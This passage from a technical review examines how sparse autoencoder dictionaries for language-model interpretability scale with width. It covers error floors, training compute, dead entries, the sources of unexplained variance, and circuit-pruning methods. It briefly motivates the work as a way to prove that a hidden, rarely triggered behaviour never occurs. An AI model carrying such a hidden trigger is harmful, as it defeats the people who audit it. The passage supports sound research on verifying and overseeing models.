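Halving the removable part therefore takes 2^(1/0.163) times as many entries, which is about 70.

| Dictionary width | Removable part | Total unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 30.8% | 50.7% |
| 131,072 | 22.0% | 41.9% |
| 1 million | 15.7% | 35.6% |
| 16.8 million | 10.0% | 29.9% |
| 1.2 billion | 5.0% | 24.9% |
| 85 billion | 2.5% | 22.4% |

The last three rows are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues did train a dictionary with 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens, but they ran out of compute before its error stopped falling and left it out of the series.

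Solving the formula for width gives the number of dictionary entries needed to reach a chosen error. An error of 30% needs about 16 million entries, 25% needs about a billion, and 21% needs something like 10 trillion. The last figure is very sensitive to the exact height of the error floor.

Allowing more active entries makes the curve steeper and the floor lower. At k = 128, the exponent is 0.22, the floor is 17.7%, and halving the removable part takes 23 times as many entries instead of 70. However, the description of each token is four times as long. Once k gets close to the number of dimensions in the layer, the autoencoder can reproduce anything and the formula no longer holds.

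The decline may be slow because each extra entry captures something rarer than the last. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a dictionary with too few entries recovers the most common features, and that a wider one adds rarer ones. If the i-th most common feature's contribution to the variance falls as i^(−1.163), then the total contribution of all features after the first n falls as n^(−0.163), which is the decline seen in GPT-4. Word frequencies in ordinary text fall off at a similar rate.

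Koriagin and colleagues' fit for Llama-3.1-8B, also at k = 32, looks very different from the GPT-4 fit. It has a floor of 24% and a width exponent of 0.49, so the part of the error that depends on width halves with every fourfold increase in width. But between widths of 16,000 and 128,000, the measured total error falls at almost the same rate, by 19% of its starting value for Llama and by 17% on the GPT-4 curve. Most of the difference between the factor of four for Llama and the factor of 70 for GPT-4 comes from the fits' different floors, and an eightfold range of widths is too narrow to estimate a floor well.

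### Error measured as lost compute

An error of 30% is hard to interpret, because the missing part of the activations might affect the model's predictions a great deal or hardly at all. Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations with the 16-million-entry autoencoder's output, ran the rest of GPT-4 on it, and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. They calculated that training an ordinary language model to predict equally well would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. If training compute grows as the square of model size, that model would have about a third as many parameters as GPT-4.

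The more common way to report the same test makes the dictionary look far better. It compares the loss (the prediction error) with the loss when every activation at the layer is set to zero. By that measure, the 16-million-entry dictionary preserves 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, and developers pay a lot to reduce a loss from 2.18 to 2.0.

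The 10% figure is the most useful number in this literature, but it may overstate how much of GPT-4 the dictionary explains. It covers one layer, and replacing several layers would probably lose more. It is also an average over ordinary text, so a feature that appears once in ten million tokens barely affects it, and the trigger for a hidden behaviour could be such a feature. Finally, the test measures only whether the entries reproduce the activations, not whether people can interpret them. Gao and colleagues say that many of the activations they looked at in GPT-4 did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

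### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models need wider dictionaries, with a worse exponent. This finding comes from a single family of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine them. The paper describes the trend in two sentences and gives no formula for it.

Their results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, are consistent with this. The exponent is about 0.26, so halving the removable part takes about 14 times as many entries, compared with 70 for GPT-4. However, the two models differ in more than size.

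Koriagin and colleagues report that dictionaries with 32,000 entries and k = 32 left 20.4% of the variance unexplained for Qwen3-1.7B and 25.7% for Qwen3-8B. If unexplained variance for the larger model falls with width as fast as it did for Llama, the larger model's dictionary would have to be about ten times wider to reach 20.4%. The larger model has fewer than five times as many parameters, so the required width would be growing faster than model size. This estimate is very rough because it uses a slope from a different model and rests on single training runs.

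Zaher and colleagues fitted curves to 844 released autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters. The exponent varies considerably between layers. It is about 0.15 in both models five-sixths of the way through, at k = 50, which they note is close to the 0.18 that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4. But the 0.18 applies only to the removable part of the error, while the Gemma figure comes from fits without a floor. A straight line through the GPT-4 curve between widths of 16,000 and 128,000, ignoring the floor, has a slope of about 0.10. Compared this way, GPT-4 seems to have a worse exponent than the much smaller Gemma models. The autoencoders also differ in type, error measure and length of training, any of which could explain part of the gap.

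*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares released dictionaries for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B and finds lower error in the larger models. This appears to contradict the results above, but the error was probably lower because the share of entries active at a time was over a hundred times higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

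*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) already provides the dictionaries needed to plot a much better curve of error against model size. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four depths in each model, it includes residual-stream dictionaries at the same four widths, from 16,000 to 1 million, and the same three levels of sparsity. The paper's evaluation focuses on how error trades off against sparsity at a given width. Anyone plotting the curve would need to check that the wide dictionaries had finished training and correct for the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside that direction is about 2.1 times the reported figure.

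*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, covers seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, but it sets dictionary width by a rule of thumb. For the ordinary (dense) models, the dictionary has 16 entries for each dimension of the layer. From the 2-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter one, the parameter count grows by a factor of 13.5 and the dictionary by a factor of 2.5. If larger models need much wider dictionaries to reach the same error, dictionaries sized this way will explain less of each model as models grow.

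A few comparisons consistently suggest that larger models need disproportionately wide dictionaries, but none of them supports a reliable estimate of the exponent. Barez and colleagues advise treating comparisons between such studies as reference points, because the baselines, model families and sparsity limits vary so much.

### Training cost and dead entries

Training compute grows faster than the width of the dictionary. The work per token is proportional to the number of entries, n, because the encoder must calculate a value for every entry before discarding most of them. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips nearly all the other work on inactive entries. The number of tokens needed also rises, roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4. Total compute therefore grows as about n^1.65, so a dictionary 70 times as wide takes about 1,100 times as much compute to train.

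As an example, we assume the GPT-4 law applies to a hypothetical subject model with a trillion parameters, a layer width of 20,000 and training compute of 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

| Dictionary width | Removable part | Compute to train one dictionary (operations) | Relative to training the subject model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 10% | 2.7 × 10^22 | 0.02% |
| 1.2 billion | 5% | 3 × 10^25 | 25% |
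| 85 billion | 2.5% | 3.5 × 10^28 | 290 times |

The first row assumes 40 billion training tokens, which wasn't quite enough for GPT-4, so the compute actually needed would be somewhat higher. The table also covers only one layer. Training a dictionary with 16.8 million entries for each of a hundred layers would take about 2% of the model's training compute, which a large company could easily afford. Halving the removable error in every layer, however, would take 25 times the model's training compute.

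The number of training tokens can't keep growing this slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that if width grows faster than the number of tokens, each dictionary entry gets fewer training examples. Once tokens have to grow in proportion to width, compute grows with the square of the width, so a dictionary 70 times as wide takes about 5,000 times as much compute.

Variety in the data matters as well as quantity. Koriagin and colleagues fixed the total amount of training and varied the number of distinct activations, repeating them as needed. Dictionaries with 16,000 entries needed 20 million distinct activations to perform nearly as well as possible, and dictionaries with 128,000 entries needed 160 million. If the same ratio held for larger dictionaries, one with 16.8 million entries would need about 20 billion. Repetition can't replace variety because an autoencoder can't learn a feature that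 never appears in its data. A feature that occurs on one token in ten million has about a 14% chance of being missing from a random sample of 20 million tokens.

Wide dictionaries also tend to fill up with dead entries, which never become active and so explain nothing. An entry usually counts as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. An entry that TopK never selects gets no training signal, so it cannot recover. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million entries on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of them, roughly a third, were alive, according to Gao and colleagues. If the GPT-4 law applied to this dictionary, the removable error would be about 18% higher than if all 34 million entries were alive.

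A growth curve should use the number of live dictionary entries. The share of dead entries often rises with width, and a curve plotted against nominal width then looks too flat, so a reader may mistake a training failure for a lower limit on unexplained variance.

Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead entries with two changes. They initialized each entry's encoder weights parallel to its decoder weights, and they added a second training goal, which trains dead entries to reproduce what the live ones missed. In a GPT-2 test without such measures, up to 90% of entries died. With both changes, only 7% were dead in the 16-million-entry dictionary, and the second goal increased compute by about 10%. *Qwen-Scope* reports almost no dead entries with the same goal, in dictionaries of up to 128,000 entries.

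At still greater widths, a typical healthy entry would count as dead under this definition. With 32 active entries per token, the average entry is active once every 520,000 tokens in a dictionary of 16.8 million entries, but would be active only once every 37 million tokens in a dictionary of 1.2 billion.

### How many features there could be

The curves show how error has fallen so far, but not how many features there are to find. The theoretical limit on that number is very different depending on whether a network only has to represent features or has to compute them.

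The number of features a layer can represent in superposition depends on how much their directions may overlap. In d dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε (where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical) is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). It is therefore possible to choose about exp(dε²/4) directions so that no two overlap by more than ε. With an allowed overlap of 0.1, this gives about 70 billion directions in a layer 10,000 wide. Doubling the width to 20,000 squares the number, to about 5 × 10^21.

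In a layer 20,000 wide, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.007, and 32 active features together add noise of about 0.04 to the reading of any other feature. Shi and colleagues report that, to read back every combination of active features, a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimization, a slower method that searches for the best combination, needs a smaller width, roughly proportional to the number of active features.

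Computing new features takes much more room. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, proved that for certain families of true-or-false tasks, the number of features a network can compute is limited to slightly less than its number of parameters. A counting argument shows why. Suppose a network has a million true-or-false inputs and has to compute a million features, each of which is true when a particular pair of inputs are both true. There are about 5 × 10^11 possible pairs, so specifying one takes 39 bits, and the weights have to hold 39 million bits to specify the pairs for all the features. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, cite a measurement that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the network needs about 20 million parameters.

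For a trillion parameters, the same arithmetic gives a limit of about 30 billion computed features, at nearly 70 bits each. Because the residual stream accumulates the output of all earlier layers, a single dictionary near the end of the model might need an entry for most of these features. By the estimates above, training a dictionary that wide would take about 50 times as much compute as training the model. The limit also grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. If dictionaries had to grow as fast, the pairwise check in Gross's plan for proofs about language models would have an exponent close to 3, well above training compute's exponent of 2.

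This is an upper limit, and the real number of features may be much lower. The theorem applies to networks that must be able to perform any task in a family, whereas a trained network performs one set of tasks and may use many of its parameters to do a few things more accurately. The figure of 2 bits comes from measurements of stored facts, and a different value would change the limit proportionally. The argument also covers only features that the network computes by combining others. A feature that a layer passes along from the input uses almost no parameters, but a dictionary still needs an entry for it.

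Estimating dictionary width from the number of features assumes one entry per feature, but autoencoders often don't learn that way. A dictionary that is too small may merge things that occur together, such as sidewalks and trees, into one entry. As the dictionary widens, a broad feature may split into several narrower ones, though *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that the broad feature will return at still greater widths if k is chosen well. Because extra entries can go to finer versions of features already found, the width needed for a given error could exceed the number of features the network computes.

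## What the unexplained part consists of and whether it can be removed

The curve for GPT-4 levels off at about 20% unexplained variance with 32 active entries. A wider dictionary will eventually capture the part of this remainder that comes from rare features, but it does little about the parts that come from noise in the model or errors the autoencoder adds.

### Three quantities called dark matter

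People use the term "dark matter" for three different measurements, which Shi and colleagues list. The most common is the share of variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, which was at most 35% for the dictionaries that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The second is the share of the input's influence on the output that passes through error terms, which researchers add when they trace circuits to account for whatever the dictionary missed. That share was 39% in one 18-layer model. The third is the share of prompts left without a satisfying explanation. Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that their circuit diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

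These percentages can't be compared, because they are shares of different things. If 10% of the influence passes into error terms at each step, 19% does so over a path of two steps and 34% over a path of four, even though the dictionaries are equally good. A single missing step can also leave a prompt without a satisfying explanation, even if the dictionary reproduces nearly all the variance. Nobody has a formula for converting one of these figures into another. Most studies of what makes up the missing part concern activation variance.

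### Splitting the error

Engels and colleagues studied the error of public dictionaries for three language models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They ran 300 passages of text through each model and kept about 247,000 activations. For each activation, they recorded the error vector, which is the activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction of it. They then fitted a linear regression on 150,000 examples to predict the error from the activation, and scored it on the rest.

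A linear regression can detect features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose an activation consists of 5 units of a feature in the dictionary and 3 units of a missing feature in a perpendicular direction. The error is those 3 units, and a linear map that keeps only the missing direction returns them exactly. Errors that the autoencoder adds are harder to predict. If it reconstructs the known feature as 4 units instead of 5 whenever certain other entries are active, the error depends on which entries are active, and a linear map generally can't reproduce it.

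The regressions score 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. Across models, layers and dictionaries, predictions of the error vector scored between 0.15 and 0.72, and predictions of its squared length scored between 0.70 and 0.95. The squared length should be predictable if the error is mostly a sum of missing features. For example, a feature that is perpendicular to the others and is either absent or present with strength 3 adds 0 or 9 to the squared length, so the amount it adds is always three times its strength.

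Engels and colleagues summarize the vector result by saying that about half of the error is predictable. Shi and colleagues warn that the score is an average over the coordinates of the activation, not a share of the total error. Suppose one coordinate has 99% of the error variance and a score of 0.9, and another has the other 1% and a score of 0.1. The average score is then 0.5, although the regression predicts 89% of the variance.

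Nonlinear error is what remains after adding the regression's prediction to the autoencoder's output. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stays roughly constant as the dictionary widens, provided the number of active entries stays the same. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, with about 60 active entries, it is 12.2% of the variance. For the total at that layer, Engels and colleagues fitted

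unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317).

The paper attributes the part of the error that shrinks with width to absent features, which the dictionary has not yet learned. The floor of 18.6% is higher than the nonlinear error of 12.2% because it also includes some linearly predictable error that extra width doesn't remove.

| Dictionary width | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
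|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 12.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.2% |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 19.0% |

The widest dictionary in the fit has about a million entries, so the last row is an extrapolation. If it holds, making the dictionary a thousand times wider than that would gain only 3 percentage points. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as width grew, but those layers had too few dictionaries to confirm the trend.

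### How firm the floor is

The floor of 18.6% may be too high, because the widest dictionaries in this collection probably stopped training too early. Zaher and colleagues note that the 16,000-entry dictionaries trained on 4 billion tokens and the million-entry ones on 16 billion. If the number of tokens needed grows with width as it did for GPT-4, the million-entry dictionaries would have needed about 60 billion.

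A small correction to the widest dictionary's error would lower the floor substantially. If full training would have reduced the fitted error at a width of about a million by one percentage point, from 21.9% to 20.9%, then a curve through that corrected point and the original curve's points at widths of 16,384 and 131,072 would have a floor of about 12%. The lasting linear error would then disappear, leaving only the nonlinear part.

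The flat line for nonlinear error comes from the same dictionaries, so a slow decline could also have gone undetected. Still, Engels and colleagues found the same pattern token by token. As dictionaries widened, the linear error on a given token shrank but the nonlinear error mostly didn't, and wide dictionaries did badly on the same tokens as narrow ones.

### Is the nonlinear error really different?

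If the nonlinear error consisted only of more missing features, a second autoencoder should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Entries learned from the nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of whether an entry's description predicts when the entry is active. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains a smaller share of missing features than the linear error, but still contains some.

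Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of sparse features and a dense component, which is spread over too many directions for a few entries to describe. The error would then come from features not yet learned, the dense component, and errors the autoencoder introduces. Under this hypothesis, the lasting linear error is mostly the dense component, and the autoencoder introduces most of the nonlinear error.

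To check that the regression can separate these sources, they treated an autoencoder's output as a real activation, so they knew every feature in it. They then hid some dictionary entries and added noise. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activation, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. But the method failed on artificial activations built from 100,000 random directions. The interpretation therefore depends on unlearned features being arranged much like the learned ones, which nobody has checked.

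Better encoding removes little of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best entries, using the same number of active entries. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear part barely changed. Dictionaries for earlier parts of the model could predict at most about 10% of the total error. Allowing more active entries reduced the nonlinear error, which suggests the sparsity limit is one of its causes.

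### Entries that tile one curved feature

Treating each feature as a single direction is an approximation. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A feature that occupies a curve or surface like this is called a feature manifold. Two coordinates are enough to locate any point on a circle, but an autoencoder trained to use few active entries can lower its training loss slightly by assigning a separate entry to each short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of entries.

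This tiling uses up entries that could have captured rarer features. Michaud and colleagues assume that training puts each additional entry wherever it reduces the loss most. They describe the choice with two exponents:

- The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α means that rare features are rarer.
- The loss on a curved feature with n entries is proportional to n^(−β), so a smaller β means that tiling keeps paying off for longer.

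If β < α, the share of entries used for common curved features keeps rising as the dictionary grows, so the number of features captured by a dictionary with N entries grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). If α < β, the number of captured features grows in proportion to N, so tiling does not lower the growth exponent.

In one simulation, the most common feature was curved, every other feature needed a single entry, and α was 0.5. With β far below α, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. The arithmetic can be reproduced with β = 0.05. Once the curved feature has 97 million entries, adding another reduces the loss by 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), or about 2 × 10^(−10), taking the most common feature's frequency as 1. The feature ranked 2.9 millionth has a frequency of (2.9 million)^(−1.5), also about 2 × 10^(−10). The next entry therefore reduces the loss by about the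 same amount whether it goes to the curved feature or to a new one, and by then 97% of the dictionary's entries represent the curved feature.

Tiling could also look like a floor in the loss. With β = 0.05, widening a dictionary 64-fold, from 16,000 entries to a million, lowers the loss on the curved feature by only 19%. Someone fitting a curve over that range could easily mistake such a slow decline for a constant.

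Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows either exponent. They estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the entries of two Gemma dictionaries are active. That estimate looks mistaken, because the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to −(1+α) in their own formula. This would make α negative over the measured range, which would favour new features over tiling. The frequencies of dictionary entries may also differ from those of the model's features, since tiling would distort the entries' frequencies.

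The value of β depends on the shape of the feature. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre, as points would if a feature could vary in strength, the loss stopped falling after about two entries per dimension. They consider this the more realistic case and the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

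Heavy tiling should also leave many entries pointing in nearly the same direction. In the Gemma dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues examined, at most about a hundred entries had a neighbour that close, and in the dictionary they checked in detail, those neighbours were all dead. This makes runaway tiling unlikely there. Milder tiling does seem to occur. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on Llama-3.1-8B by Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in which the variance explained on a curved feature kept rising even after the number of entries far exceeded the feature's dimensions.

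### Curvature and dimension, layer by layer

If curved features limit what dictionaries can reconstruct, layers with more strongly curved activations should be harder to reconstruct. Zaher and colleagues tested this with the 844 Gemma 2 dictionaries by comparing the exponent at each of the 68 layers with the shape of that layer's cloud of activations. Their main measures of shape were intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally, so a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when rolled up. Curvature is how quickly the activations bend away from a flat approximation.

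Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in exponents between layers of the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. Shape and exponent both change gradually from layer to layer, so some of the agreement between them could come from depth alone. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers. Predictions from dimension and curvature together scored 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. The best formula based only on depth scored −0.29 and 0.18, and a negative score means the predictions were worse than guessing the average. A formula fitted to one model also predicted the other model's exponents almost as well as one fitted to those exponents.

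These exponents come from straight-line fits without a floor, since most layers have only two dictionary widths in common. Three layers of the smaller model have enough widths to fit a floor. Across those layers, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose when the fit had no floor, but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when it had one. Curvature therefore seems to raise the floor, so fits that omit the floor make the decline look slower than it is. The fitted floors in the larger model also rise with curvature and dimension, though again at only three layers.

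Zaher and colleagues then built 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently. The surfaces had 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space, and 13 were exactly flat. They trained autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 entries, 32 of them active, under the same stopping rule at every width. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in error at the greatest width, and dimension for 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

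The limit of seven dimensions comes from counting directions. A smooth surface with d dimensions has d flat directions at each point and can bend into up to d(d+1)/2 more. The total is 27 for six dimensions, which 32 active entries can cover, and 35 for seven, which is too many. The six Gemma layers with fitted floors have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26, which gives 135 to 377 directions by the same count, compared with 50 active entries. Raising the number of active entries into the hundreds might therefore remove much of the curvature error, but the description would no longer be very sparse.

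Zaher and colleagues note that both of their models belong to one family, that their dictionaries had unequal training, and that they studied only the residual stream. Their error at the greatest width is also not the same as a floor at infinite width. It is doubtful that curvature creates such a floor, because a wide enough dictionary could have an entry for every small patch of a surface. Shi and colleagues also note that curvature alone doesn't establish one. But the error could still fall far too slowly with width to matter in practice. On a 20-dimensional surface, halving the distance between neighbouring entries takes about a million (2^20) times as many entries.

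A more serious problem is that the curvature measure may partly detect noise. For each activation, it compares the variance outside the main local directions among the 30 nearest activations with that among the 200 nearest. Thirty points can spread into at most 30 directions around the activation, and 200 points into at most 200. Dense noise around a flat surface would therefore raise the measure too. The artificial flat surfaces had no noise, so the tests on them don't rule this out.

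### Weighing the explanations

Rare features explain well the part of the error that shrinks steadily as width increases. They also account for the success of the linear regressions, but the explanation for the remaining error is disputed.

Dense noise is a simple candidate for the unexplained part. Zaher and colleagues describe a test in which Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. At the rate for noise, halving the error takes about 34 million times as many entries, so such noise in a model would look like a floor on the error in any feasible experiment. The test doesn't show that models contain this noise.

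Some training faults certainly exist. At the first layer of the larger Gemma model, the dictionary with 128,000 entries has a higher error than the one with 16,000, which shouldn't happen if both are fully trained. Other faults are too small to explain a floor near 20%. For example, the Gemma autoencoders return activations about 10% too short, but an otherwise perfect reconstruction that was 10% too short would miss only about 1% of the squared length.

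Most plausibly, the published floors are somewhat too high, but a real remainder would survive better training because a short list of fixed directions doesn't describe it well. The evidence can't yet separate noise from curvature, since both slow the decline in error and raise the curvature measure. Adding known amounts of noise to the artificial surfaces would show, with little effort, how well the measure distinguishes the two. The other missing experiment is to train dictionaries to convergence over a wide range of widths at many layers of a real model.

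### Variance and behaviour

Squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses that variation. On average, it is still a reasonable guide to how much an error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored, so leaving out the nonlinear error makes predictions worse.

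Individual directions can differ greatly from this average. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no detectable effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 entries for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found the directions in which changing the activations most affects the model's chance of producing a particular word, now or later. They split a vector representing a concept into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The 16-direction part typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top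 five answers in 59% of trials, whereas swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A dictionary that captured only the remainder would score above 90% on explained variance and miss most of the effect. One group ran these tests on proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues, who review the work, found no replication.

High explained variance doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries on it. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but their entries closely matched only three of the true directions. When some features were much more common than others, the match rate rose to between 7 and 9%, and almost all the matches were among the most common features. If dictionaries trained on real networks behave similarly, part of the explained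 variance is no better understood than the unexplained variance.

### Consequences for a proof

A proof may still be possible even if some of the error can't be removed. But a proof bounds the length of the error vector, and percentages of variance understate that length because variance is length squared. An error with 12.2% of the variance typically has a length about 35% of the activation's distance from the average. Cutting the error to 1.2% of the variance would still leave its length at 11% of that distance, and later layers may amplify it.

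Rare features make a proof longer. On the Gemma curve, going from a million entries to a billion lowers the unexplained variance by 3 percentage points, but it also multiplies the number of feature pairs by a million, and the pairwise proof plan has to check every pair. A proof that a hidden behaviour never occurs can't leave out rare features, because one of them could trigger it.

The linearly predictable error is easier to include. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, the regression is a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, with about 0.14% as many entries as the model has parameters. Adding its prediction to a 16,000-entry dictionary lowers the unexplained variance from about 31% to 12%, which is below the fitted floor for any dictionary width. This shortens a proof only if a few directions account for most of the prediction. Otherwise the proof has to track all 3,584 dimensions again and loses the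 benefit of having few active entries. Engels and colleagues suggest building a small dense channel of this kind into future autoencoders. If the dense component has no such structure, a proof has to treat it as structureless noise and assume its worst-case effect.

If the cause is curvature, the large amount of work a proof requires comes partly from the dictionary. A proof could describe a circular feature by a single angle and bound the model's behaviour over all angles, instead of treating dozens of arcs as separate features. In the simulation with 100 million entries and 3 million features, replacing each feature's entries with one description of its curve would reduce the number of pairs to check about 1,100-fold. Growth estimates based on ordinary dictionaries would then overstate how fast the work has to grow.

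Errors caused by poor dictionary training provide no information about the model, but they loosen a guarantee as much as the model's own noise does, because the proof has to bound the error of the particular dictionary it uses. Training the dictionary longer or improving its encoder would tighten the guarantee without anyone learning more about the network.

A proof could save work by leaving out variation that doesn't affect behaviour, but only after showing that the variation has no effect on any input the claim covers. The direction with 593 entries had no detectable effect after the first token, so a proof that dropped it everywhere could still be wrong about the first token.

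## How to measure the growth of circuit size

A circuit shows the steps a model takes from its input to its answer, usually for only one behaviour. A dictionary doesn't show these steps, only what a layer can represent. The number of connections in a circuit depends on several choices made by the person pruning it, and these can affect the count more than the model's size does.

### Pruning a network to a circuit

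The procedure starts with a task that has a clear right answer. One of the 20 tasks Gao and colleagues used for their weight-sparse models is to decide whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a Python variable. The answer depends on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string, and the prompts differ only in that line. The next step is to fix a target accuracy. Gao and colleagues used a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

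Gao and colleagues then search for the smallest set of nodes that reaches the target. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each node has an on-off switch, and switching it off freezes its activation at its average over the training data. The switches are set by training, which penalizes both errors on the task and every node left on. A small change to a switch has no effect, so its gradient is zero, and the training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

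The last step is to count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues report the geometric mean over their tasks, because a few very large circuits affect it less than they affect the ordinary average. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary average is 505.

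Researchers who study ordinary models often use a method called ACDC instead. It tries removing one edge at a time and makes the removal permanent if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. Faster methods estimate the importance of all the edges at once and keep the highest-scoring ones.

### Choices that change the count

In ordinary models, a node is usually a whole attention head or MLP block, so an edge carries many numbers instead of one. Counted this way, Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters, has only 1,324 edges. A circuit of 400 edges includes nearly a third of them, whereas 400 individual weights would be a tiny fraction of the model's parameters.

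Circuit size also depends on the ablation method, which determines what replaces a removed part's output. Suppose an attention head outputs 5 on every input. If ablation sets that output to zero, the model may break, so the head stays in the circuit. If ablation uses the head's average output, nothing changes and the head drops out. A third method, resampling, takes the replacement from a similar prompt with a different answer. This preserves whatever the two prompts share, so the circuit explains only what differs between them.

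*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares published methods on a single task in GPT-2 small. The prompt mentions two people, such as Anna and Tom, and says Tom gave a book to someone, so the next word should be "Anna". Faithfulness measures what share of the model's average preference for the right name the circuit preserves. A value above 1 means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does.

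| Method | Circuit size | Faithfulness with averages | Faithfulness with resampling | Model errors reproduced with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 15% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 0.89 | 12% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.49 | 1.00 | 11% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 0.91 | 42% |

For Edge Pruning and EAP-IG, Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest circuit they tested that had a faithfulness of at least 0.85 under resampling. One method's circuit is about 25 times larger than the other's, for the same model, task and standard. The methods may divide the model into edges somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large. Switching methods partway through a growth curve could therefore produce almost any trend.

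The last column shows a weakness in the usual accuracy targets. With averages as replacements, all four circuits agree with the model on at least 97% of the prompts it gets right, but on fewer than half of those it gets wrong. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model fails scores well on the task but omits whatever causes the failure. Starting from the circuit found by hand, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence. On a new set of 26,000 prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Someone looking for rare failures needs this larger circuit, even though average agreement over all prompts is almost the same for both.

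The test of the finished circuit can also be too lenient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running a circuit. The strict test keeps only the chosen edges. The lenient test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one chosen edge, so edges that aren't counted in the circuit's size can still contribute to its accuracy. The lenient test raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

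### Weight-sparse models

Forcing most weights to zero makes circuits much smaller. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well, and pruned both for each task. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

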